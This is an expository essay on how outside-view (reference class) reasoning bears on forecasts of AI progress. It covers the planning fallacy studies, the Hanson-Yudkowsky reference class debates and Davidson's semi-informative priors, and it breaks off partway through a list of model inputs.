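# Whether the outside view favours cautious or bullish forecasts of AI progress

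## What the outside view and the inside view are

An outside view is a forecast based on what happened in similar past cases, and an inside view is one based on how the case at hand works. To forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), people can look at how earlier technologies or predictions turned out, which is the outside view, or at what today's systems do and what would have to change for them to do more, which is the inside view. Many people consider the outside view the sober choice and expect it to favour slow progress, because projects run late and promised revolutions rarely arrive on time. Others expect faster progress because economic growth has accelerated before, test scores have risen steadily or past forecasts were too low, and they also call this the outside view. The dispute persists partly because nobody has yet built a machine with the full range of human abilities,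 so people can disagree about which past cases are similar, and partly because people now use the phrase for several different methods.

### Where the distinction comes from

The idea goes back to Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, followed by a paper of the same title in 1979. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information describes the particular case. For a publisher who wants to guess the sales of a new novel, it covers the author, the style and the plot. Distributional information, or base-rate data, describes the spread of outcomes in similar cases, such as the sales of other novels. The set of similar cases is the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how soon, an outcome occurred in that class. A forecaster who takes the "internal approach" works through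 the parts of the specific problem, while one who takes the "external approach" treats the problem as one of many.

Dan Lovallo, a management scholar, recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that he and Kahneman coined the present names later, in about 1993, the year of Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. Under their strict definition, someone taking the outside view essentially ignores the details of the case, does not try to forecast its course step by step, and looks instead at "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects".

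Their illustration has become the standard one, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, reprints it at length. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked every member to write down how many more months the team needed to complete a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and to picture them at the same stage. About 40% of those teams had given up. The rest, as far as the expert could recall, had all taken seven to ten years. He added that Kahneman's team was, if anything, slightly below average in resources and potential. The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

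The expert had known these figures, yet his own written estimate had matched everyone else's. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, a later retelling, Kahneman explains that the team extrapolated from the chapters they had already written, which were the easier ones and which they wrote when their commitment was probably at its peak. They could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies that would delay them. Kahneman and Tversky had made the same point about a building, which opens on time only if no delivery comes late, no workers strike and bad weather doesn't interrupt the work. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will occur may be large. A base rate reflects such mishaps without the forecaster having to list them, because earlier teams had mishaps of their own.

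Kahneman calls the close match between forecast and outcome in his anecdote "surely a fluke" and admits that one man's recollections fall short of scientific standards. But he claims that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. It supplies a baseline prediction, the one a forecaster would make knowing only the case's category. The forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case.

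People resist base rates even when they are shown them. *The outside view*, a chapter in Collins's online textbook, describes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan (2004) in which participants chose a treatment for an invented disease after seeing each treatment's success rate and a story about one patient. Only 39% chose a treatment with a 90% success rate when the patient in the story did badly, while 78% chose a treatment with a 30% success rate when the patient did well.

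### What the planning experiments found

Kahneman and Tversky called the habit behind the curriculum team's mistake the "planning fallacy". People trust the schedule for their own project although they know that similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) ran the first careful experiments on it, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis and asked when each would submit. The average best guess was 33.9 days, but the students who submitted took 55.5 days on average, and four others had not submitted when the researchers closed their records two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students met their best guess, and fewer than half met the date they had predicted on the assumption that everything would go as poorly as it possibly could.

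Students who predicted later dates did tend to finish later, with a correlation of .77 between predicted and actual times. They knew a good deal about which theses would take longer than others, but much less about how long theses take in general.

A second study covered ordinary tasks such as essays, laboratory reports and cleaning a flat. Students were on average 74% certain that they would finish their academic projects by the time they had predicted, but they finished only 37% of them by then. In a third study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About three quarters of their remarks were about how the task ahead would go, and only 7% were about similar tasks in the past.

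Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, popularised two later experiments by Buehler's group in his essay *Planning Fallacy*. In one, people asked to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average, so the detailed planning had made people more optimistic but no faster. In the other experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. The students said, when asked, that they had usually finished such work one day before the deadline.

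Those essays show the outside view at its best, because a forecast based on the past record would have been exactly right. Yudkowsky therefore advises asking how long similar projects took and disregarding whatever seems special about the current one. The 1994 experiments support this advice less strongly. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group predicted immediately when they would finish. Another first recalled how they had done on similar assignments. The rest did the same and also wrote a plausible story in which they finished this assignment at their usual time.

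| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and tied them to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling the past had almost no effect on its own. Tying it to the present task removed the optimism on average, because predictions that were too late now balanced those that were too early, but the typical error stayed as large as before. The students remembered finishing such work about one day before the deadline. They finished this assignment in 4.3 days when they had a week and in 9.1 days when they had two, so a forecast based only on what they remembered would have been far too pessimistic.

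In the last of the 1994 studies, other students predicted when these people would finish. These observers saw the deadline and the person's own prediction, along with the person's thoughts, past record or both. On average, the people doing the assignment had guessed 1.3 days too early, while the observers guessed 1.7 days too late.

Base rates predict better than plans when there are many similar cases and planners' errors run mostly in one direction. We can't assume that either condition holds for AI. The planning fallacy also concerns people's predictions about their own work. A laboratory that announces when it will finish a system is like the students predicting when they would finish their theses, so it seems reasonable to expect the system later than announced. An economist or tournament forecaster who predicts what the laboratory will do is closer to the observers, who predicted finishing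 dates that were too late. We can't infer the size or even the direction of the bias in AI forecasts from experiments on undergraduates, but those experiments are evidence against the popular version of the outside view, which holds that everything takes longer than anyone predicts.

### Turning the idea into a procedure

Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw away what they knew about a case. Their procedure has five steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive guess about the present case, estimates how well such guesses usually predict, and then moves the guess toward the class average. If *m* is the class average, *x* the intuitive guess and ρ the correlation between guesses of this kind and actual outcomes, the corrected forecast is

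*m* + ρ(*x* − *m*).

Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. To estimate ρ, the editor asks how often he would pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts. If the answer is 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. It would range from 4,000 for an editor with no skill to 12,000 for one with perfect foresight.

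A similar rule applies to the range of uncertainty. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. If the correlation ρ is 0.4, the range for the case is 92% as wide, so a forecaster with modest insight into a case should give a range only slightly narrower than that of someone who knows only its category.

The formula raises unusually low guesses and lowers unusually high ones, so it has no built-in bias towards slow change. With a reference class full of rapid change, it would forecast rapid change. It does favour ordinary outcomes, though. Kahneman and Tversky themselves raised the objection that the procedure is very unlikely to predict an outcome beyond anything seen before. They answered that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others. That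 settles the matter for a publisher judging many manuscripts. It is less clear what the answer implies for a single unprecedented event, where mistakes can't be averaged over many cases.

They also acknowledged that some problems are "essentially unique", because little or no relevant distributional information, such as base rates, exists. The expert then has only singular information to go on. One of their examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. That looks uncomfortably like asking when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a person.

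As a partial remedy, they suggested forecasting a different quantity. The cost of a novel product has no obvious reference class, but the percentage by which development projects exceed their budgets does, because many kinds of project share the factors that make planners unrealistic. Whether this approach works for AI depends on which reference class AI belongs to, and forecasters disagree about that.

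Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, built a practical method on percentages of this kind. According to the Project Management Institute's article *Planning for the planning fallacy*, he simplified the original procedure by comparing predicted with actual costs across a large sample of projects. Collins reports typical cost errors of 44% for rail, 33% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. A planner can then correct a new estimate by the typical error for its class, so a railway budgeted at £1 billion gets a baseline of about £1.44 billion. Planners used the method for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail line.

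Even here, someone has to choose the reference class. Collins reprints Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 advice to a manager planning a plant that will make olefins, a group of industrial chemicals, with a new processing technology. Other kinds of chemical plants that also used new technology may be a better guide than the obvious comparison, existing olefin plants, because the newness may matter more than the product.

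Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, describes a looser practice in *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Dan Gardner. Superforecasters, the generalists with the best records in those tournaments, tend to start with a base rate and then adjust it for the particulars of the question, without a fixed formula. The order matters because people's final answers tend to stay close to the number they started from, and a base rate is a safer starting point than a plan.

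### Cautious and bullish forecasts of what

A cautious forecast of AI progress is one in which capabilities improve more slowly or later, and a bullish forecast is one in which they improve faster or earlier. Neither label describes how careful policy should be. Someone may want strict regulation because they hold a bullish forecast.

People also apply the two labels to forecasts of different things. Some forecasts are about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Others are about economic use, such as how many firms adopt AI or how much it adds to output, or about the arrival of AGI. Forecasters can agree about one of these and disagree widely about another, since a system may score well on a test long before firms reorganise their work around it.

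The three targets also differ in how much a forecaster can learn from experience. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time instead of 2%. Weather forecasters who gave ranges for the next day's temperature were an exception, and their stated probabilities closely matched the outcomes. The psychologists attributed this to the fact that similar conditions recur and forecasters soon learn what followed.

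Benchmarks come closest to that situation. There have been many, and results arrive within months or a few years, so forecasters can find out how wrong they tend to be and in which direction. Economic use has fewer past cases, such as the spread of earlier technologies, and adoption depends on cost, law and habit as well as capability. The arrival of AGI has no past cases, and two forecasters may give different dates only because they define it differently. A good record on benchmarks is some evidence of skill in forecasting AGI, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody can yet compare forecasters' records on the two.

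### The quarrel over the term

By 2021 the words had drifted a long way from their origin. In that year Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasts of AI, published *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay urging people to stop using the phrase altogether. Two years earlier he had studied the research on forecasting and recommended the outside view warmly. Since then he had noticed people, himself included, giving the name to many different things. His list includes:

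- reference class forecasting, the original meaning;
- trend extrapolation, which continues a measured series into the future;
- correction for a suspected bias, such as adding years to a forecast because people who think AI important tend to expect it soon;
- deference to a crowd, whether of experts, markets or conventional opinion;
- the "anti-weirdness heuristic", which is distrust of a claim because it sounds like science fiction.

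He estimates that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, but this is an impression from conversations he remembers, not a count.

Kokotajlo's main complaint is that people treat the experiments and forecasting tournaments that support reference class forecasting as if they also supported everything else on the list. His clearest example is correction for bias. The original lesson was that a reference class can correct a bias because it supplies a number that doesn't depend on the forecaster's intuition. Someone who adds a few years to a forecast of AGI "on the outside view" has usually picked the size of the correction by intuition and has not looked for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo also objects to the common practice of choosing some outside-view methods and some inside-view methods and weighing them by feel, which he writes is neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson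 of the tournaments.

The loose use of "outside view" matters because the methods it covers tend to favour different forecasts. Distrust of strange claims nearly always favours caution about AI. Trend extrapolation has more often favoured bullish forecasts, and deference favours whichever view the chosen crowd holds. A forecaster who uses the term loosely can pick the method that supports a conclusion already reached and still claim the authority of the outside view.

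Kokotajlo opens with an exchange that shows how differently two people can use the phrase. Someone had told him that no one has ever seen an AGI "takeoff", a rapid rise in capability once such systems exist, so any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would be more effective if there had been many takeoffs to learn from. He is right on the original definition, and Kahneman and Tversky's remark about the leukaemia cure supports him. The other speaker probably meant that detailed stories about an unfamiliar event deserve little trust. That is a reasonable worry, but doubting the inside view does not provide a reference class to use instead.

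In a long review beneath the essay, one reader called the ban "way too strong". The reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and those concepts survive. The reviewer had often gained from remembering to take the outside view, thought many of the listed uses were legitimate, and believed that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had done more harm than good in conversation. The reviewer suggested instead asking what the speaker means whenever the phrase comes up. Kokotajlo found this moderate version sensible but stood by his own, and said that they disagreed about how such conversations go in practice.

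Another reader defended the wide meaning by contrasting the methods on Kokotajlo's two lists. The "outside" methods rely on patterns and the general shape of events, while the "inside" methods, which include detailed causal models and subject expertise, rely on mechanisms and specific claims about how things work. That contrast is real, and it helps people keep track of what an argument is meant to do. Extending a line on a chart, for example, is different from explaining why the line should bend. But this reader gave up the claims Kokotajlo had attacked, accepting that calling an argument "outside" does not make it better, give it scientific support, or make it the only outside view on the question.

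A few cases are hard to classify even this way. Kokotajlo put Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of AI timelines on both of his lists. It counts as an inside view compared with simply extrapolating economic growth, and as an outside view compared with simply deferring to the head of an AI company. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another usage, in which the inside view is what a person concludes alone and the outside view also takes into account what other people believe.

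The planning experiments bear only on the outside view in the strict sense, and even then their support for it is conditional. Trend extrapolation, deference to a crowd and distrust of strange claims may each deserve some weight in a forecast of AI, but each needs its own evidence. Calling each method by its own name makes it easier to see whether that evidence exists.

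## Choosing a reference class for something that has not happened before

Every outside-view forecast starts with a choice of past cases, and the choice is hard because any event belongs to many classes. An insurer estimating a customer's chance of dying within a year can look at people who share the customer's age, weight or illness, and each group gives a different figure. No one is identical to the customer in every way, so the insurer has to choose among these groups.

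Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn wrote about it in 1866 and the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1949. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) says the problem arises when people can classify an event in several ways and its probability depends on which way they pick. People who think of probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies face it too, because they need a starting probability before they weigh the evidence and often take it from a class of similar cases.

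### One man, three base rates

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, use an example from the 1970s. Of the 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. The crowd includes 10 former boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. One attendee, Alfred, is a Canadian former boy scout. The chance that he paid is 1% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 90% if we treat him as a former scout and 67% if we treat him as a Canadian. Nobody has a separate figure for Canadian former scouts, because Alfred is the only one.

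Venn saw that two principles conflict in such cases. A narrower class resembles the individual more closely, but a class that is too narrow has too few members to give a reliable figure. Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which good statistics exist. Under that rule we would use former scouts rather than the whole crowd, but we can't use it to choose between scouts and Canadians, since neither group contains the other. Many philosophers have concluded that no inference is possible in this situation. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues instead that people can often still draw a reasonable conclusion.

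In the rodeo example, the numbers happen to be enough to determine whether Alfred paid. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so at least one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both, so he paid. We can work this out by combining the counts with a fact about Alfred, but not by debating which of the three percentages is the right one.

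Forecasting AI is harder than this, because forecasters disagree about which reference classes AI belongs to and usually have no counts for any of them.

### The exchange of 2005

In October 2005, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, posted *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) to extropy-chat, a mailing list about future technology. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about and don't check how long similar innovations took. At the time, he was using the outside view as a reason for caution.

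Yudkowsky (2005), in the same thread, answered that no past situation is similar enough to the arrival of AI to permit an outside view. He thought the method needs cases that come from nearly the same process, like repeated rolls of one die. Anything looser is an analogy, and people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be. He also thought that anybody who tries to predict when AI will arrive is bound to fail, which counts against both bullish and cautious forecasts.

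Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such strict requirement. He also proposed a reference class for this problem, made up of all past predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented. Researchers could work out what fraction of these predictions came true and how long the successful ones took, then adjust for other features of each prediction. This would give an estimate even to someone who knew nothing else about AI.

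Yudkowsky thought one can't do this. Someone choosing a class may already have an answer in mind, and will let it influence which class seems relevant. He asked why Hanson had not picked all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had compiled a list of predictions of unprecedented events, so the researcher would have to decide case by case what counted, and would more easily remember the cases that suited the thesis. Kahneman's curriculum team did not have this problem, because other curriculum teams were the obvious comparison.

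In his last message, Hanson agreed that people bias their results if they discard cases because of which way those cases would move the answer. But he argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, citing simple formulas that often beat expert intuition. He also quoted a warning by Kahneman and Lovallo, who had found that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have useful statistics about similar ones.

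Yudkowsky described a real danger, but somebody could count the cases in Hanson's class, and its base rate isn't obvious beforehand. Powered flight and nuclear weapons would be successes if the people who predicted them called them unprecedented. Nobody on the list did the counting, so the exchange produced no number for either side. Hanson's claim that crude outside views help also rested on research about recurring problems, and the dispute was about whether AI resembles one.

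### Reference class tennis

*The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008) resumed the argument with a dialogue based on Plato's claim that the living come from the dead, because waking comes from sleeping. Its Plato defends this as an outside view and likens his critics to a software manager who insists that his own project won't be late. His opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't light again the next day. Neither can show which resemblance matters. Phaecrinon takes this as a warning that the outside view may not give a good estimate when a new thing has many plausible reference classes. He adds that two people who argue about how a process works internally may eventually find something to test, while two people with different "self-evident" classes have no way to make progress.

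Plato gets some good replies. Someone who has seen only humans sleep has a poor reference class for guessing how long a cat sleeps, but it may still give the best estimate available. Two people who agree on how to argue about internal workings may also end up agreeing on something false.

Later that year Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest precedent he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and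 video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small AI project to do better.

Yudkowsky accepted these facts about Engelbart but disagreed that an AI project belongs in the same reference class. He thought the right precedents were far larger events, such as the appearance of human brains, and he excluded even farming because it "sets too low a standard". He attributed Engelbart's failure to how slowly the team's output fed back into its own ability to improve.

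A blogger called taw argued on LessWrong that readers should dismiss the "singularity", the idea that self-improving AI will transform the world. Taw placed it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and wrote that none of those beliefs had ever come true. Taw invited readers to find a convincing class in which the singularity was highly probable, but doubted that they could.

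Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, replied by contrasting taw's class with one of Hanson's. Hanson had listed the rare occasions when growth sped up (the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and extrapolated to a future economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky called this exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis". He then offered his own class, the origin of life and the origin of human design. Each fundamentally changed the kind of process that produces complex, well-adapted things, and anyone who expected the world to carry on much as before would have been badly wrong.

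He was complaining that people can find a precedent for any outcome once they know it, not asking readers to accept that class. If one AI suddenly outstrips everything else, they will compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they will compare it to farming, and if nothing much happens, they will compare the predictions to failed prophecies of apocalypse.

Yudkowsky illustrated what an outside view needs with the students who plan to finish their work early and finish just before the deadline. His forecaster has well over a hundred such records, and the new assignment resembles the old ones as much as they resemble each other. It is then sensible to predict "one day early" and disregard the student's explanations. Hanson's list has only a handful of entries, which describe brain sizes, hunting populations and industrial economies. Yudkowsky found Hanson's extrapolation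 interesting but did not think that experiments on homework justified relying on it alone.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to stop the discussion and had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments. He described the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum, where a forecaster's position depends on the abstractions, or general concepts, they use to group cases. Forecasters near the outside end use surface features already known to be informative, while those near the inside end use concepts about internal workings and longer chains of inference. Hanson proposed comparing abstractions openly by their reliability, their ambiguity and how well people have predicted with them before, and he asked Yudkowsky to do this for "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky preferred to list the bare events without labels and ask how much one could infer from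 them about AI. He thought the step from farming to self-improving AI looked weak once the labels were gone.

Hanson and Yudkowsky soon disagreed about which reference class to use for contact with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious outside view was the record of earlier contacts. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead extrapolate the trend in those contacts, which he said grew more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens.

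One commenter thought the outside view works in more cases than Yudkowsky allowed. Tetlock had found that experts on politics and foreign affairs generally did worse than simple statistical models, although the experts knew far more about each case. That is a good argument against limiting the method to homework and shopping. But Tetlock could score many forecasts against many outcomes, which nobody can do for the arrival of AGI.

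Hanson's suggestion is the most useful result of these exchanges because it gives both sides the same test. A forecaster can check how well each abstraction, such as "technology", "prophecy" or "self-improving system", has worked for sorting past cases. The test is harder for some abstractions to pass, because people have long used "technology" in forecasts, while "self-improving system" had hardly any record when Hanson asked for one.

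### Testing the cautious argument

The argument that taw made has a general form that many people use without spelling it out:

1. AI belongs to class C.
2. Events in C rarely or never happen.
3. The details of AI should not move the forecast far from the base rate of C.

With taw's choice of C, the first premise is true but gives the argument little support. Some people do speak about AI as others have spoken about the end of the world, so their belief belongs in the class, but it also belongs in many others. The members of taw's class are beliefs, while a forecast of AI progress is about machines. If earlier prophets failed because they reasoned from scripture or hope, we should ignore AI forecasts reached in the same way, but their failure gives us little reason to doubt a forecast based on measurements of software. The class also concerns the coming of a new world, and AGI could arrive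 without producing one, at least for some time. Even a sound version of the argument would therefore not establish that capabilities will improve slowly.

The second premise depends on a count of past prophecies, which taw did not supply. If a historian found 100 independent prophecies that had all failed, the record would make a high success rate implausible, but it would not show that the rate is zero. With a true success rate of 3%, 100 failures in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. A count of prophecies of total destruction would also be biased, because nobody would have survived to record a success.

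Some readers challenged this premise by changing the class slightly. One suggested inventions that altered the basic conditions of human life, such as farming, mass production and computers, which gives a success rate above zero. This was not quite a fair substitute because, as another reader pointed out, taw had asked about predictions, and it is easy to believe in an invention after somebody has made it. Still, the class was easy to change, which shows how much the base rate depends on how the class is worded.

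The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is also the best supported. The planning experiments support it for students' essays, and Tetlock's results support it for politics. But under Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula, the forecast stays at the class average only if guesses about individual cases are uncorrelated with outcomes, and taw did not estimate that correlation for AI.

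Strong evidence about a case can also overcome a very low base rate. Suppose 1% of the claims in some class are true, and a researcher finds evidence that is 50 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:99 to 50:99, or a probability of about 34%. Roth and Tolbert retell a case in which someone overlooked strong evidence. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, was walking through his Washington club when a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were, so she took him for an attendant. But all the attendants wore uniforms, so his clothing was a far better guide than his race and should have settled the matter.

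The three premises can support a bullish forecast equally well. If C is the class of growth accelerations, the second premise becomes "events in C bring much faster growth", and the third implies that we should distrust anyone who says that AI will be different. Hanson came close to this argument in the passage that Yudkowsky quotes, where he told readers to expect excuses for why the next acceleration would be an exception to the outside view, and to be wary of them. So whether the argument favours cautious or bullish forecasts depends almost entirely on the choice of C.

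### Five classes for AI

The table below covers taw's class, Hanson's growth accelerations, Yudkowsky's pair of origins and two other common comparisons. A general-purpose technology is one that spreads through most industries, as steam power and electricity did. An optimising process, such as natural selection or human engineering, is one that produces complex, well-adapted designs.

| Reference class | Number of past cases | Forecast it supports | Main weakness |
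|---|---|---|---|
| Failed prophecies of a new world | Many, but without an agreed list | Very cautious: it won't happen | Its name already includes the outcome |
| Ambitious research goals | Many, depending on what counts as ambitious | Fairly cautious: success is unlikely in any one year but may come eventually | Goals differ greatly in difficulty |
| General-purpose technologies | A modest number | Cautious about how soon the economy changes, bullish about how much | The technologies already worked when they began to spread |
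| Growth accelerations | Three or four | Bullish: much faster growth, with little warning | It leaves out inventions that did not speed up growth |
| Origins of new optimising processes | Two | Very bullish about the size of the change, with no date | There are only two cases, and they differ enormously |

The large classes in this table mostly support caution, and the two smallest support the most bullish forecasts, partly because of how people built them. Great transformations are rare, so a class that contains only transformations will be small, and every case in it will be dramatic. Such a class can help us estimate how large the change would be if AI turned out to be another transformation, but not how likely that is, because it leaves out the candidates that came to nothing, such as Engelbart's project. The class of failed prophecies has the opposite fault, since it leaves out any prediction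 that came true. Both classes would be more useful if people defined them in terms they could apply before knowing the result, such as "technologies whose developers expected them to transform the economy".

Whether the outside view favours a bullish or a cautious forecast also depends on the question. Drawing on the history of accelerations, Hanson expected the next one to be very fast for the world as a whole, but he doubted that a single small AI team would pull far enough ahead to take over. In the debate with Yudkowsky, he reasoned that our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form, while farming and industry left competitors much less unequal. He attributed the difference mainly to information, which leaks more easily between competitors than it once did.

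### What would make a choice defensible

Yudkowsky refused in 2005 to list what makes a reference class obvious, because he expected biased forecasters to argue about every item on the list. That is a fair worry, but taw and Hanson each had a class that seemed natural to them, and the two classes support opposite forecasts. Some explicit requirements seem better than relying on what looks obvious, and the exchanges supply four: the forecaster should fix the class in advance, the class should have many cases, those cases should differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other, and the class should predict cases the forecaster has set aside.

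It may already be too late to choose a reference class for AGI in advance, because anyone who has followed the debate knows which forecast each familiar class supports. A forecaster can partly make up for this by using a list that somebody else compiled for another purpose, or by publishing the result for every class they considered. Tom Davidson, for instance, used four classes in his forecast of AI. When forecasters publish results for several classes, readers can see how much the forecast depends on the choice of class, and they have reason to distrust any single figure if the results vary widely.

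A reference class with few cases is compatible with very different base rates. Suppose a class has two members and both changed the world suddenly. If only 30% of such events are sudden, two out of two will still be sudden 9% of the time, so we can hardly rule out that rate. Ten sudden cases out of ten would rule it out for practical purposes. By this standard, the two most bullish classes in the table are weak evidence about base rates.

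Similarity is harder to judge. Yudkowsky limits the outside view to cases that are "no more dissimilar to the next case than to each other". Christmas shopping qualifies because it changes by about the same amount each year. When the new case differs more than that, he regards the comparison as an analogy, and he was still defending this rule in 2021. One critic answered that even treating this year as another draw from the same process as the past ten requires judgement, although that judgement is much easier than it is for AI. The rule can also admit a class simply because it is very mixed. Animal brains, farming and factories differ so much from each other that AI hardly stands out among them.

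The last requirement helps close that loophole. The forecaster sets aside one past case, predicts it from the others and compares the prediction with what happened, then repeats this for every case. If the members of a class have little in common, the predictions will be poor, and the typical error shows how wide the forecast range for the new case should be.

This kind of testing becomes much more powerful when there are many predictions, as Roth and Tolbert show. They call a model consistent with a reference class if its average prediction for the class is close to the observed rate. Two models may be consistent with every class checked so far and still disagree about many individuals, but those individuals form a class too. Suppose one hospital model gives 200 patients a 40% chance of readmission and another gives the same patients 10%. If 12% of them return, the first model is wrong about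 this group and its makers can correct it. Researchers can remove any large and widespread disagreement by repeating this step. They can't do the same for a single person, because one outcome is compatible with both 40% and 10%.

AI research is young, but parts of it can meet these requirements reasonably well. Forecasters of benchmark scores can write down their reference class beforehand, check it against older tests, and soon learn how accurate their forecasts were. They still have to allow for how benchmarks are chosen, because researchers tend to avoid tests that current systems already pass or that no system will pass for decades. Ambitious research goals could supply a fairly large class, with some cases held back for testing, provided that the list includes goals people abandoned and forgot. Whether building AGI resembles those goals as much as they resemble each other would remain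 a matter of judgement.

The last test isn't available in advance for AGI itself, because there will be only one first arrival. A forecaster is therefore much like Yudkowsky's Plato, who has watched only humans sleep and must guess how long a cat sleeps. He can reasonably start from eight hours, but he should give a wide range and revise his estimate quickly once he learns something about cats.

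## Estimating arrival from years of effort without success

People have tried and failed to build AGI since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth founded the field of AI. A forecaster can use the length of that effort as evidence without knowing anything about how AI works. The most developed version of this idea is in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

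Davidson imagined someone isolated since 1956 who learns once a year how many researchers the field has, how much computing power it uses, and whether anyone has built AGI. He asked what chance this person should have given, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. Davidson counts software as AGI only if it can do the same work as a human at no greater cost. The year 2036 comes from a 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's chief executive, who had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10%.

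### Laplace's rule of succession

The starting point is a problem posed by the French polymath Pierre-Simon Laplace. If someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of *N* days, what chance should they give to its rising tomorrow? Three sunrises in a row would hardly justify certainty. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that, before any observations, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After *N* sunrises, the chance of another is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

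If each year of AGI research counts as a trial, and all *N* trials so far have failed, Laplace's rule gives a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of success next year. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

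Laplace's rule is too optimistic when applied to 1956. With no failures yet, it gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people could have known that before any AI research had failed. The early optimism also inflates the later forecast, because under the rule the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived already.

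The rule's estimate also depends on how we divide time into trials, even though this choice changes nothing about the research. With one-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 91%. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

Davidson argues against relying only on the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. A building that has stood for one month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings do, so an estimate should take into account what we know about buildings in general as well as the age of this one.

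### The four inputs

Davidson's model keeps Laplace's method of learning from failures but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes or leaves implicit:

- the first-trial probability, *f*, which is the chance of success given to the first attempt before any failures;
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures lower that chance;
- the start date, before which the absence of AGI tells us very little;
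- the definition of a trial, which could be a year of research or a given increase in researchers or computing power.

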